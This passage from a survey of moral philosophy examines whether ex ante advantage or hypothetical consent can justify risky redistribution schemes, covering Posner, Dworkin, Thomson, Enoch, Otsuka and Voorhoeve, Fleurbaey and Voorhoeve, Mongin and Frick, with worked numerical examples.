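The philosopher Jules Coleman raised a similar objection, which Craswell (1992) summarizes. Posner had justified efficient rules on two grounds, that they were efficient and that it would be rational for everyone to consent to them. Coleman replied that the second adds nothing to the first if the consent is entirely hypothetical and our only reason for believing in it is that the rule is efficient.

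Posner might be able to meet the second condition in some cases. If many of the thousand people had recently staked most of their own savings on gambles with similar odds, officials would have some evidence, independent of expected utility calculations, about what these people would accept. But that evidence would apply only to those who had gambled. Someone who had turned down every such offer could cite her refusals against the officials.

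Posner could also drop the claim about consent and say that it is fair to apply a rule to people if the rule was in their interest beforehand. Many people find this plausible for traffic law. But he would have to specify what point in time counts as "beforehand".

### Before what?

Dworkin made this point against Posner too, and his 1973 article already illustrates it with two examples from horse racing. It may be in your interest to bet on a horse before the start, but not at the same odds after it has stumbled at the first turn. If you hold a ticket on a longshot, you might happily sell it before the race for twice what you paid. It doesn't follow that someone may take it for that price when the longshot is about to win.

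The names-first version of the scheme, (e), has the same problem. Suppose the officials hold the lottery in stages and collect the losers' holdings on Friday. Each day they publish a shorter list of possible losers, and anyone no longer on it is safe and will get 14.

| Day | Names on the list | Chance of losing for someone on the list | That person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1,000 | 1% | 13.87 |
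| Tuesday | 100 | 10% | 12.7 |
| Wednesday | 20 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Thursday | 10 | 100% | 1 |

Cancelling the scheme would leave everyone with 10. On Monday and Tuesday, continuing is in the interest of all thousand people. By Wednesday, twenty of them would be better off if the officials stopped, because the gamble stops being worthwhile for those on the list once the list has fewer than 33 names. The same ten people lose the same amount whichever day we choose, but after Tuesday the officials can no longer say that the scheme is good for everyone.

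By contrast, if we move the date back to a time when people knew almost nothing about how their lives would go, a great many schemes look like good bets for everyone. Harsanyi's observer is the extreme case. A defender who may choose any date can therefore justify far too many schemes.

The officials decide on Monday to hold the draw, so Monday is the obvious time to judge whether the scheme is in people's interest. But they could still change their minds on Friday, so they also make a decision then, when they know exactly whom going ahead will hurt. There is less room for dispute about timing when people have actually agreed to something. A woman who buys a lottery ticket is bound from the time she buys it, and can't claim a refund because one would now be in her interest. People who merely have an interest in a scheme do nothing comparable that would make one moment decisive.

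A past interest can sometimes count. Compulsory health insurance is a good bet for many people at the start of the year, though in hindsight it is a waste of money for those who stay well. Few of us think that healthy people are entitled to a refund in December, even though many of them never chose to join. But insurance takes a modest premium from many people to protect the few who would otherwise face ruin, whereas the scheme ruins a few people to provide a moderate gain for the rest. It is much easier to justify holding people to their earlier interest when they lose only a premium than when they lose nearly everything they have.

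### The trolley and the surgeon

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave past advantage a more limited role. Since the 1970s she had been trying to explain why a bystander seems to be permitted to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one worker, when a surgeon may not cut up a healthy person to save five patients who need organs. According to *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2023), her original explanation was that turning the trolley violates the worker's rights but the bystander is justified in doing it.

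Her 1990 explanation is based on what was to people's advantage earlier. Suppose the six people are track workers, and chance determines where each works that day. Before they know their positions, each has a five-in-six chance of being among the five, and therefore of dying if the bystander is going to let the trolley run on. If the bystander is going to turn it, each has only a one-in-six chance of dying. So it was to the advantage of all six that the bystander would turn the trolley, including the one who will now be killed if it is turned.

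The six would presumably have agreed to this if asked, but Thomson's explanation depends on the advantage, not on whether they would have agreed.

It also matters that the workers were once in the same position. If the lone man on the side track never works on the main line, turning the trolley was never to his advantage, and this explanation doesn't cover him. The surgeon's case is usually similar, because the healthy man and the five patients did not start the day with equal chances of needing an organ. He may have been at low risk all his life, in which case a practice of cutting up healthy people to save sick ones was always against his interests. Even people at average risk might accept a slightly shorter life expectancy to avoid having surgeons who might do this.

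Harris's survival lottery could be to everyone's advantage before the draw, yet killing the donor would still seem wrong. So such an advantage can at most help to justify an act that already has a good deal in its favour.

Thomson's account is a problem for the view that Dworkin's point about timing settles the matter. By the time the bystander acts, chance has already put the one worker on the side track, and that worker has everything to lose. The names-first scheme has the same order of events. If an earlier advantage makes it permissible to turn the trolley, the officials' late action does not by itself make the scheme wrong.

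But the trolley case differs because five people will die if nobody acts, and each of them has as much at stake as the one. If the officials do nothing, everyone keeps 10. Acting would impose losses of 9 on some people so that others could gain 4. Someone could accept Thomson's explanation of the trolley and still think that an earlier advantage is too weak to justify those losses.

*Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* notes that Thomson later changed her mind about the trolley and concluded that the common intuition was mistaken. In a 2008 article she imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. If he wouldn't sacrifice himself to save the five, she argued, he may not sacrifice someone else. The same argument would be awkward for officials who left their own holdings out of the draw. It also removes the main example in which an advantage in advance was supposed to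 make killing permissible, though such an advantage might still justify lesser harms.

### Enoch's partial defence

Thomson and Dworkin both suggest that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it, and that we should look directly at those reasons. Enoch replied in 2017 that this inference is too hasty. One fact can hold because of another and still be the one that matters. A substance may be soluble in water because of any of several physical structures, but its solubility may be what explains some biological effect, since the effect would have been the same with any of them. Similarly, an unconscious patient might have accepted a transfusion because she fears death, because she has a duty to her family or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, since it may be enough that she would have said yes.

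Enoch thinks this defence works less well when the claim is about what someone would have agreed to if *rational*. Asking that already means asking what there was good reason to agree to. The usual claim about the thousand people is of this kind, since it rests only on a calculation of their prospects.

In Enoch's strongest cases, two more unconscious patients would refuse blood if they were awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the man, but that treating the woman is at least more problematic. Her refusal reflects a commitment central to who she is, while the man may regard his fear as something to overcome. Thomson had suggested that if doctors should not treat such a woman, it is because the transfusion would be bad for her. Enoch disagrees, because the woman might admit that survival would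 be good for her and still believe that her religion forbids the treatment.

If Enoch is right, we can learn something from hypothetical consent that we can't learn from a person's interests. But this is as likely to count against a reallocation scheme as for it. Some of the thousand might have no strong feelings about what they own, while others might belong to a religious community that forbids gambling, or have built their lives around a farm. The scheme could be a good bet for all of these people and still violate the deepest commitments of some.

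Enoch then distinguishes two reasons why consent matters. *Nonalienation* is the concern that people's lives should reflect their deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is the concern with who has the final say. If his daughter keeps the salt from him for the sake of his health, she doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, but she still wrongs him if he insists on having it, because the decision is his. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but not the concern for sovereignty, because a decision he would have made under other conditions is not the decision he made.

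Enoch thinks we care a great deal about sovereignty in politics. A dictatorship whose policies suited everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship if the people had no say. He concludes that accounts that base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". He also suggests that contracts are mainly about sovereignty, which may be why Dworkin's remark about hypothetical contracts has seemed so convincing.

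Actual consent can also be suspect. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, applies the same distinction to adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options. People who have learned to expect very little might agree to a gamble that others would find insulting. They would have made the decision themselves, but it may not reflect what they most deeply wanted.

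### Asking the owners

Property seems to be mostly a matter of sovereignty. An owner can refuse a generous offer for a foolish reason, and the refusal normally stands. Enoch cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. Many of the thousand people might feel the same way about the scheme, and officials who could ask them don't have the doctor's excuse of being unable to ask.

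The officials do have Posner's excuse that asking everyone is expensive and that a single refusal could block a plan that would benefit all the others. The strength of this excuse depends on whether the scheme can go ahead without the people who refuse. If it can, officials could let people choose whether to join and wouldn't need hypothetical consent. If 900 joined, they would expect nine losers and 891 winners at the original odds, and the other hundred would keep their 10. The losers would be in much the same position as the lottery player, but with a better bet, as long as they understood the risk and weren't under pressure to join.

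Some schemes have to include everyone. A country cannot easily have one liability rule for the drivers who want it and another for the rest, and a reform of the whole system of ownership might be similar. Because somebody has to choose a single rule for all, it matters more that the scheme is a good bet for each person. But sovereignty still counts against letting officials decide alone based on a calculation. A vote before the draw would give all thousand people a say, though anyone who voted no and then lost nearly everything could still truthfully say she never agreed.

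## 2009 to 2016: deciding as one would with full information

Officials who act without everyone's agreement can still defend themselves by saying that they did their best for each person, given what they knew. In 2009 the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve began to argue that this defence works well when a gamble affects one person but may fail when it affects several. Voorhoeve and the economist Marc Fleurbaey then used the idea to argue directly against ex ante Pareto.

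### One patient or many

*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) starts with a young adult who will soon develop one of two impairments, with a 50% chance of each. The slight one would make it difficult to walk more than two kilometres. The very severe one would confine her to bed, apart from spells in a wheelchair that someone else has to push. A stranger can give her one of two treatments, but only before anyone knows which impairment she will get. Treatment A works only on the very severe impairment, and would let her sit up by herself all day, though she would still need help to move about. Treatment B would cure the slight impairment but have no effect on the very severe one.

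According to *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases* (Algander and Reisner, 2016), Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys in which people tended to be indifferent between the two treatments, A and B. If preferences are a guide to utility, A and B have the same expected utility for the patient, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it reasonable for the stranger to share the patient's indifference.

The stranger might instead have to choose one treatment for a group, half of whom will develop one impairment and half the other. The possible benefits are the same size as before, but the survey respondents favoured A, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree. The single patient's two futures are both hers, so she can accept a worse outcome in one for the sake of a better one in the other. In the group, B would cure people who would be fairly well off anyway, while others remained bedridden.

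Otsuka and Voorhoeve were arguing against prioritarianism. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to bad final outcomes has to choose A even for the single patient, and even if B would be slightly better for her in expectation. Porter (2012, *In Defence of the Priority View*) finds nothing counterintuitive in this, because the very severe impairment is so much worse. Algander and Reisner add that Otsuka and Voorhoeve assume that morality follows self-interest when only one person is affected, which prioritarians deny.

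Otsuka and Voorhoeve also have an argument that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose a prioritarian has decided how large a gain would just justify an equal risk of some loss to the same person. Now suppose the gain would go to one person and the loss to another. They think the same gain is no longer enough. Porter replies that a prioritarian can deny that anything has changed. His reply is consistent, but it means treating a risk someone runs for her own benefit exactly like one she runs for somebody else's.

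The thousand-person scheme resembles both of these cases. Beforehand, each person is like the single patient, who bears both the risk and the chance of gain. Afterwards, ten people have lost and 990 others have gained. So we can't judge the scheme from the two impairment cases alone.

### Adam and Bill

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve designed an example with the same mixture. Adam and Bill are ten-year-olds with excellent vision who will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, helps them. She can make only one of two medicines, which both boys would take. The egalitarian medicine will leave each of them considerably impaired, able to make out shapes at a moderate distance but not to recognize a friend across the street. The risky medicine will preserve one boy's excellent vision and leave the other severely impaired, and each boy is equally likely to be the lucky one. Excellent vision has a utility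 of 1, considerable impairment 0.8 and severe impairment 0.65. If a coin toss determines who is lucky, the possibilities are as follows.

| Medicine | Child | If heads | If tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Egalitarian | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

Ex ante Pareto requires the risky medicine, since 0.825 is more than 0.8 for both boys. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject this verdict by means of what they call the *Principle of Full Information*. In its basic form, it tells you that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way now. The argument then runs:

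1. Suppose Teresa knew that the risky medicine would give Adam 1 and Bill 0.65. She should choose the egalitarian medicine, because raising the worse-off boy from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more than raising the other from 0.8 to 1. (This is an assumption about what is right under certainty.)
2. If the coin will land heads, that is exactly what the risky medicine will do. With full information, Teresa would therefore choose the egalitarian medicine.
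3. If the coin will land tails, the boys change places, and she would choose the egalitarian medicine again.
4. There is no other possibility, so Teresa already knows what she would choose with full information. By the principle, she should choose the egalitarian medicine now, and ex ante Pareto is wrong about this case.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject a justification Teresa might want to give the boy who does badly, that she weighed his chance of excellent sight against his risk of severe impairment as a guardian concerned only with him would have. They argue that an ideal guardian would know which medicine was actually in his interest. If each boy had an ideal guardian, the two guardians would disagree, and Teresa would side with the guardian of the boy who was going to do worse. She doesn't know which guardian that is, but her choice would be the same either way.

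They support this with a variant in which the risky medicine is certain to favour Adam, but neither Teresa nor the guardians know it. If Teresa could find out easily and at no cost, she obviously should. If she didn't, she could not justify the result to Bill by saying that the medicine had looked like a good bet for him. Officials in the hidden-fact version of the scheme, (c), would be in the same position as Teresa if a cheap test could reveal which ten people had the gene.

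Fleurbaey had made the central point without guardians, in work that a journal published in 2010. If a being who shared your values and knew everything about the state of the world could tell you which option to choose, you should follow its advice. When its advice would be the same in every state, you can work it out for yourself.

The argument doesn't rely on hindsight, because Teresa can know in advance that she will judge the result of the risky medicine to be worse than 0.8 each. Many sensible gambles look bad once they have failed, but usually nobody can know in advance that they will fail. Her reasoning also resembles the reasoning from Harsanyi's premises about the scheme, but runs in the opposite direction. Those premises imply that choosing ten losers by lot is as good as taking from ten people chosen by name, so both are justified. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve start from the judgement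 that a certain unequal result is wrong, and conclude that a gamble on who gets the worse share is wrong too.

### Risks that people share

Now suppose Adam is the only child. The risky medicine gives him an even chance of 1 or 0.65, and the safe one gives him 0.8. Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the safe one if she knew he wouldn't. She can't tell what she would want with full information, so she can't use the principle to choose. The same is true when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, which is why Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave both kinds of case out of their argument against ex ante Pareto.

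In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve give a case in which the choice they favour depends on how two children's risks are correlated. A parent of two healthy children must move to a city or a suburb before learning whether either will develop a disability. A healthy child would have a well-being of 60 in the city and 70 in the suburb, while a disabled child would have 39 in the city, where there is specialist care, and 30 in the suburb. Each child has a 50% chance of disability, so each child's expected well-being is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb. If exactly one of them will become disabled, Otsuka and Voorhoeve favour the city, because the suburb would add to the advantage of the child who is already better off. If both children will share the same fate, they favour the suburb, because neither child gains at the other's expense and the parent can truthfully tell both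 that the suburb was the better bet.

Many real risks are neither perfectly correlated nor perfectly opposed. Suppose that a separate coin toss decides how the risky medicine affects each boy. Each boy's expected value is still 0.825. But there is now a 25% chance that both will keep excellent vision, and if Teresa knew this would happen, she would choose the risky medicine. The principle therefore doesn't apply here, although it settled her choice when a single toss decided both outcomes.

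Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend the principle slightly, so that you should also choose an option if full information might make you prefer it but could never make you prefer the other. This would apply if heads led to 1 and 0.65 as before, but on tails the risky medicine gave both boys 0.8. The extended principle doesn't cover the case with two coins, where either medicine could turn out to be the wrong choice.

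### A fair chance as part of the outcome

The step-by-step argument counts only the boys' final well-being. One objection is that Bill, if he loses, at least had the same chance as Adam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distinguish two reasons for valuing equal chances. On the *prophylactic* view, a lottery is valuable because it prevents favouritism. Teresa is already known to be impartial, so a lottery adds nothing here, and she should choose the egalitarian medicine. On the *distributive* view, an equal chance is itself a good that each boy receives, and an unequal result is less unfair if the person who did worse had an equal chance.

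Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't decide between these views, but they explain how to apply their principle if the distributive view is correct. Teresa should then include the boys' chances in her description of the outcomes. She is comparing 0.8 for both boys, neither of whom had a chance of anything else, with 1 for one boy and 0.65 for the other, who had an even chance of 1. She will have to make the same comparison however the coin lands, so the principle still applies. But if the fair chance matters enough, the principle will favour the risky medicine.

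This is a significant concession. Under the principle, Teresa should judge the gamble by its outcomes, but a defender of ex ante compensation can reply that having had a good chance is part of the outcome. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve block this reply with a separate claim, that a chance stops having value for a person's well-being once it is clear that it has come to nothing. On their view, the chance does not compensate the person for what they missed, though the person was still treated fairly.

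That seems right about the thousand people, because a loser who drops to 1 is no better fed or housed for having once had a 99% chance of 14. The equal draw answers the complaint that officials singled her out. But if they had left everyone at 10, there would have been no inequality to excuse. Fleurbaey had left the formal treatment of fair lotteries for future research, and returned to it in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022).

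### What one would do under certainty

The Principle of Full Information extends judgements about known outcomes to cases of risk, but it does not determine what those judgements should be. A utilitarian who knew that the risky medicine would give Adam 1 and Bill 0.65 would choose it, because the total is 1.65, compared with 1.6 for the egalitarian medicine. She would also choose it before the coin toss, so she can accept the principle without giving up ex ante Pareto. So can a contractualist who considers only the size of each person's complaint. Bill would lose 0.15 under the risky medicine and Adam would lose 0.2 under the egalitarian one, so Adam has the larger complaint. To reach Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's answer, one has to give Bill extra weight because he will be worse off.

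Fleurbaey's method specifies how large this extra weight should be, and it also covers cases the principle does not settle. For each possible outcome, it uses the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, called the *equally distributed equivalent*. In one of Otsuka and Voorhoeve's illustrations, having one child at 70 and another at 30 is as good as having both at 45. The average is 50, so the inequality is as bad as a loss of 5 for each child. The value of a risky option is the probability-weighted average of these equivalents.

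Fleurbaey derives this rule from three modest premises. The first is a dominance requirement that closely resembles the Principle of Full Information. The second is that an option is better if everyone is certain to be better off under it. The third is a restricted form of ex ante Pareto, which applies only when everyone is sure to end up equally well off. The proof replaces every possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent. Dominance ensures that this doesn't change the value of the option. Everyone is now equally well off in each outcome, so restricted Pareto implies that options should be ranked by expected utility.

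A standard formula for the equivalent is φ⁻¹((φ(*u*₁) + … + φ(*u*ₙ))/*n*). The function φ rises more slowly at higher levels of utility, so the formula compresses large utilities, averages the results and then reverses the compression. The table applies some common choices of φ to both examples, treating zero as a meaningful floor for utility.

| Choice of φ | One boy at 1, one at 0.65 (alternative: 0.8 each) | 990 people at 14, ten at 1 (alternative: 10 each) |
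|---|---|---|
| *u* (plain average) | 0.825 | 13.87 |
| log *u* | 0.806 | 13.6 |
| −1/*u* | 0.788 | 12.4 |
| −1/*u*² | 0.771 | 8.2 |

Someone who uses −1/*u* would agree with Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve about Adam and Bill but still approve of the thousand-person scheme by a comfortable margin. Rejecting the scheme requires a much stronger aversion to inequality, because its winners outnumber its losers by 99 to one.

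In version (a), a single draw picks exactly ten losers. Whatever the result, ten people lose and 990 gain, and only their identities vary, so the principle applies. If it would be wrong to take from ten people whose names you knew in order to raise 990 others from 10 to 14, then the draw is also wrong. If it would be acceptable, the principle gives no reason to object to the draw. Most contractualists would think it wrong to take from the ten known people, while someone who accepts aggregation may well think it acceptable.

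The scheme is also open to an objection that doesn't arise for Teresa, because the officials make some people worse off, taking them from 10 down to 1. Both boys would go blind without Teresa, so even the unlucky one benefits from the risky medicine, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that their examples don't involve imposing harm. Anyone who thinks it especially bad to make someone worse off, or to seize what they own, has a further reason to reject the scheme when the losers' names are known, and under the principle that reason also applies to the draw.

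Strictly speaking, the principle does not apply to version (b), where each person faces a separate risk. There is a tiny chance that nobody loses, so nobody can be sure that they would oppose the scheme with full information. Fleurbaey's rule avoids this problem because it averages over the possible outcomes. It gives (b) nearly the same value as (a), about 8.3 instead of 8.2 with the strongest aversion in the table. But the rule needs more premises than the principle does, so a critic has more to dispute.

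In version (d), one draw decides for everybody. With full information we would want the scheme in the 99% case and reject it in the 1% case, so the principle again doesn't settle whether to adopt it. There is never any inequality, so the scheme's value under Fleurbaey's rule is 13.87 whatever φ we choose, which is high enough for approval. Fleurbaey considers the objection that a society should avoid a general catastrophe no matter what it must give up. He suspects this view is attractive only because we worry that a catastrophe for one generation would threaten the existence of the next, and he assumes that the calculation already includes everyone affected. That answer is reasonable if the calculation does include them, but an actual official would need to check, because a scheme that looks like a 1% risk to a thousand people may also endanger their descendants, who were not counted in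 the 13.87.

### Advice about screening

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve thought the conflict also arose in public health. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. Screening would detect some cancers earlier, but it would also expose many women to the physical and psychological harms of testing and follow-up tests. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Without routine screening, though, more women would die early, and they would be among the worst off.

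The parallel with Adam and Bill is imperfect. The Task Force only gave advice, so each woman could still decide for herself. Doctors may also act as their patients' agents, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that an agent shouldn't advise a woman to do something that is bad for her in expectation.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore imagine a policy that moves resources away from services that give each woman modest benefits and spends them on better training or equipment for screening. Screening would then produce fewer false alarms and would no longer be against a woman's expected interest, so doctors could recommend it in good conscience. The policy as a whole might still be slightly worse in expectation for every woman than no routine screening with the other services intact, but it would prevent many early deaths. They think that officials who are responsible for a fair distribution of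 health, as well as for each woman's expected interest, could have reason to choose it.

Their conclusion requires giving extra weight to the women who would die early, because if the package is worse for each woman in expectation, it is also worse in total when we just add up the benefits and harms. The argument is also less tidy than in Teresa's case, since each woman's risk of cancer is largely independent of the others'. With a very large number of women, however, officials can predict the overall pattern of deaths quite closely, even if they cannot rule out a very unusual result.

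Johann Frick defended ex ante justification against this argument in the same 2013 volume.

### Adults who want the gamble

Adam and Bill are children, so nobody has to consider whether Teresa should respect their wishes. If they were adults with the same information as Teresa, they would both ask for the risky medicine. Would it be disrespectful for her to refuse?

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve tentatively conclude that concern for people's autonomy does not require Teresa to defer to their imperfectly informed preferences. They doubt that such deference promotes autonomy. They also say that respect for autonomy requires deference only about choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa.

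The point about information is weak, because almost every choice we respect is made without full information. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 95% survival rate doesn't know whether she will survive, but it is still her decision. If the coin hasn't been tossed, there may be nothing more for the two men to learn. Otsuka notes in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* that we often have reasons of autonomy to do what a person actually prefers, even when an ideally rational version of that person would prefer something else. So if the men actually ask for the gamble, their request gives Teresa a reason she wouldn't have if she had only calculated that it was good for them.

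The point about ownership is much better, but it depends on the medicine being Teresa's. A benefactor can refuse to supply the means for someone else's gamble without interfering in that person's affairs. Suppose Adam and Bill each own half of the ingredients, and Teresa only runs the laboratory. If they agree to make the risky medicine and she gives them the egalitarian one, she has overruled them about their own property. She could still think they were making a mistake, since one of them will certainly end up at 0.65, but they would be entitled to make it.

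The thousand people are closer to this second situation, because the scheme uses what they already hold. If all of them signed up with a clear understanding of the odds, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's answer to the autonomy objection would no longer apply. The officials would be more like the people's agents, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that someone both men had asked to serve their expected interests may well have good reason to do what the men want. By the same reasoning, the people's ownership is a reason for officials not to go ahead without asking them.

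In *Hypothetical Choice, Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Hyams argues that a disadvantage from an unchosen risk is worse if the person would have declined the risk given the opportunity. Suppose one of the ten losers has always turned down gambles, while another would have joined the scheme eagerly. On Hyams's view, the first loser's disadvantage is worse, although both had the same prospects and neither was asked. Hypothetical consent therefore has some weight, but only as a matter of degree, and the eager loser is still disadvantaged by having 1 instead of 10.

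### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Even a unanimous vote can be weak evidence that a scheme is good for people. In *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle*, Mongin (2005; published version 2016) imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and habits to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Each group would oppose the bridge if it accepted the other's prediction. Mongin calls their agreement *spurious unanimity*, and thinks it gives an outside organization no reason to build the bridge. It isn't a reason against building either, so the organization has to work out for itself what the bridge would do.

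Mongin states the general case in algebra, but a numerical example is easier to follow. Suppose Ann and Bob each own a field worth 6 to them. Officials propose to merge the fields and give the whole to one owner, who would value it at 10, leaving the other with nothing. Ann gets it if next summer is dry, and Bob gets it if next summer is wet. Ann is 80% sure it will be dry, and Bob is 80% sure it will be wet.

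| | Keep own field | Ann's estimate | Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Bob | 6 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Ann and Bob both want the merger because each expects 8, yet it is certain to reduce the total from 12 to 10. No single probability makes it a good bet for both, since their expected shares would have to add up to 10 and one of them would get 5 or less. They can both be rational and still want the merger, because they may have seen different evidence about the weather.

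In the thousand-person scheme, everyone agrees on the odds, and the odds are correct, so this objection doesn't apply. It would apply if people disagreed about who was at risk. Suppose a much worse scheme had 600 winners at 14 and 400 losers at 1. The true expected value is 8.8, less than the 10 each person has now. If each person thought their chance of losing was only 20%, they would expect 11.4 and all vote for the scheme. Their beliefs imply an average of 200 losers, but there will be 400. An official who knew this could not treat the vote as showing that the scheme was in everyone's interest, though the voters might still have a right to go ahead with it.

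Agreement about the probabilities isn't always enough, either. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn and put it back. Only a few of the balls, say one in ten, are white. Each person then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, since the number is even only if the other person also drew one. If both say 10%, an observer who hears them can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even, though both people thought an even number unlikely. They would reach the observer's conclusion too if they compared estimates.

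Mongin also argues that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want only the first effect and the sentimentalists only the second, but both groups think the bridge is worth it overall. Mongin holds that their agreement still doesn't settle whether to build it. This is harder to accept, because people often support the same policy for different reasons, and most trade is possible only because buyers and sellers value things differently. Both groups will get a result that they prefer to having no bridge, whereas Ann and Bob both expect to win the same field, and one of them will lose everything they put in.

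## 2013 to 2018: Frick's defence of justifying risks by prospects, and its limits

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the principle that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject. In his view, the prospects people had when others exposed them to a risk can justify the risk even to those who end up losing. But he also sets a limit, which rules out some schemes that would improve everyone's prospects. The defence and the limit both respond to difficulties in Scanlon's contractualism.

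### The trouble with judging by outcomes

Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, quotes a 1982 argument by Scanlon that someone could reasonably reject a principle even if a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone, like Harsanyi's observer, would choose it. The people who do worst under the principle, whom Scanlon called the Losers, might be in a terrible position even though a different principle would leave nobody nearly as badly off.

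In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon again compared principles by their outcomes. We consider how people's lives would go if everyone followed each principle, and compare the objections of those who would bear the heaviest burdens. Suikkanen explains why Scanlon did not use prospects instead. Imagine a rule under which officials pick a tiny minority of people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the research were valuable enough, the rule would improve everyone's prospects, but Scanlon still thought it was objectionable.

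But judging by outcomes seems to forbid much more than forced experiments. Elizabeth Ashford made this objection in *The Demandingness of Scanlon's Contractualism* (2003), and aviation became a standard example. Aeroplanes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground. Each victim can object that a principle permitting flying led to their death, and nobody has an equally serious objection to a ban. Scanlon answered that people may do dangerous things if they take reasonable precautions. But some crashes will happen whatever precautions airlines take, and one more precaution might have saved the next victim while burdening each passenger only slightly. If we weigh a life against a small burden each time, we will keep requiring precautions until flying is in effect banned.

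Fried described a dilemma about all useful but risky activities. If we judge principles by outcomes, somebody can reject almost any of them, because somebody will die so that others can have a new bridge or avoid chickenpox. If we judge by prospects, people will accept roughly the principles that produce the greatest total benefit, since those are usually the best bet for someone who is as likely to gain or lose as anyone else. Contractualists could not be happy with either result, because they had hoped to offer an alternative to adding up benefits.

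Aaron James took up the same dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) and argued for justifying risks by prospects. By 2013 Scanlon had changed his mind and also held this view. Rüger notes that Scanlon credited the change to an early version of an article by Frick.

### A million children

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. We can produce only one type of vaccine, and every child will receive it. Rüger compares three possible vaccines and assigns a utility of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with one paralysed leg and 0 to death.

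| Vaccine | Effect | Expected utility for each child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | 8 |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% risk of dying and otherwise stays healthy | 9.99 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom we can identify die | 10 for most, 0 for the thousand |

A contractualist can easily reject Vaccine 3. Each of the thousand children is worse off by 8 under Vaccine 3 than under Vaccine 1, while each of the other children is worse off by only 2 under Vaccine 1 than under Vaccine 3. There is no uncertainty here, so it makes no difference whether we look at prospects or outcomes.

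The disagreement is about Vaccine 2. We should expect it to result in about a thousand deaths, and the chance that nobody will die is less than one in a 400-digit number. Someone who judges by outcomes therefore treats Vaccine 2 much like Vaccine 3, and chooses Vaccine 1 over both. Frick chooses Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1 because it is better for each child by 1.99 in expectation. With Vaccine 2, we know that someone will die, but there is no particular person whom we know will die, as there is with Vaccine 3. Frick thinks this difference matters a great deal, and that judging by outcomes obscures it.

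A utilitarian would also choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, but would be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3, since both have an expected total of 9.99 million. So Frick's view differs from utilitarianism, but only when people's prospects differ from one another's. When everyone has the same prospects, whatever is best for each person in expectation also has the highest expected total, as Fried had warned.

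### One child at a time

Frick's main argument starts with a single child, Ann, who is the only one at risk. Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to her and Vaccine 1 is worth 8, so if we want to do what is best for her, we should give her Vaccine 2. If we then discover that Bob is in the same position, the same reasoning applies to him, and giving him Vaccine 2 takes nothing away from Ann. We can keep adding children until there are a million. Whatever happens to a child, we can truthfully say that we chose what was best for that child on the information we had.

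Anyone who rejects Vaccine 2 for the million but accepts it for Ann has to explain what changes as the number of people grows. Steuwer shows how awkward this is with another example. A pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities treat the water with a chemical that gives each person a separate 1 in 40 million risk of death. Across a population of 40 million, the chance that someone will die is about 63%. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 people, it is just over 1%. If we discount a possible victim's complaint by the chance that there will be a victim, each county might be allowed to use the chemical even though the state was not. Yet whoever made the decision, every resident would face the same choice between losing a finger and taking a tiny risk of death.

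Frick first used the single-person argument in *Uncertainty and Justifiability to Each Person*, his 2013 reply to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve. Steuwer notes that they can answer it with their idea of a fully informed guardian, who would refuse on behalf of whichever child will lose.

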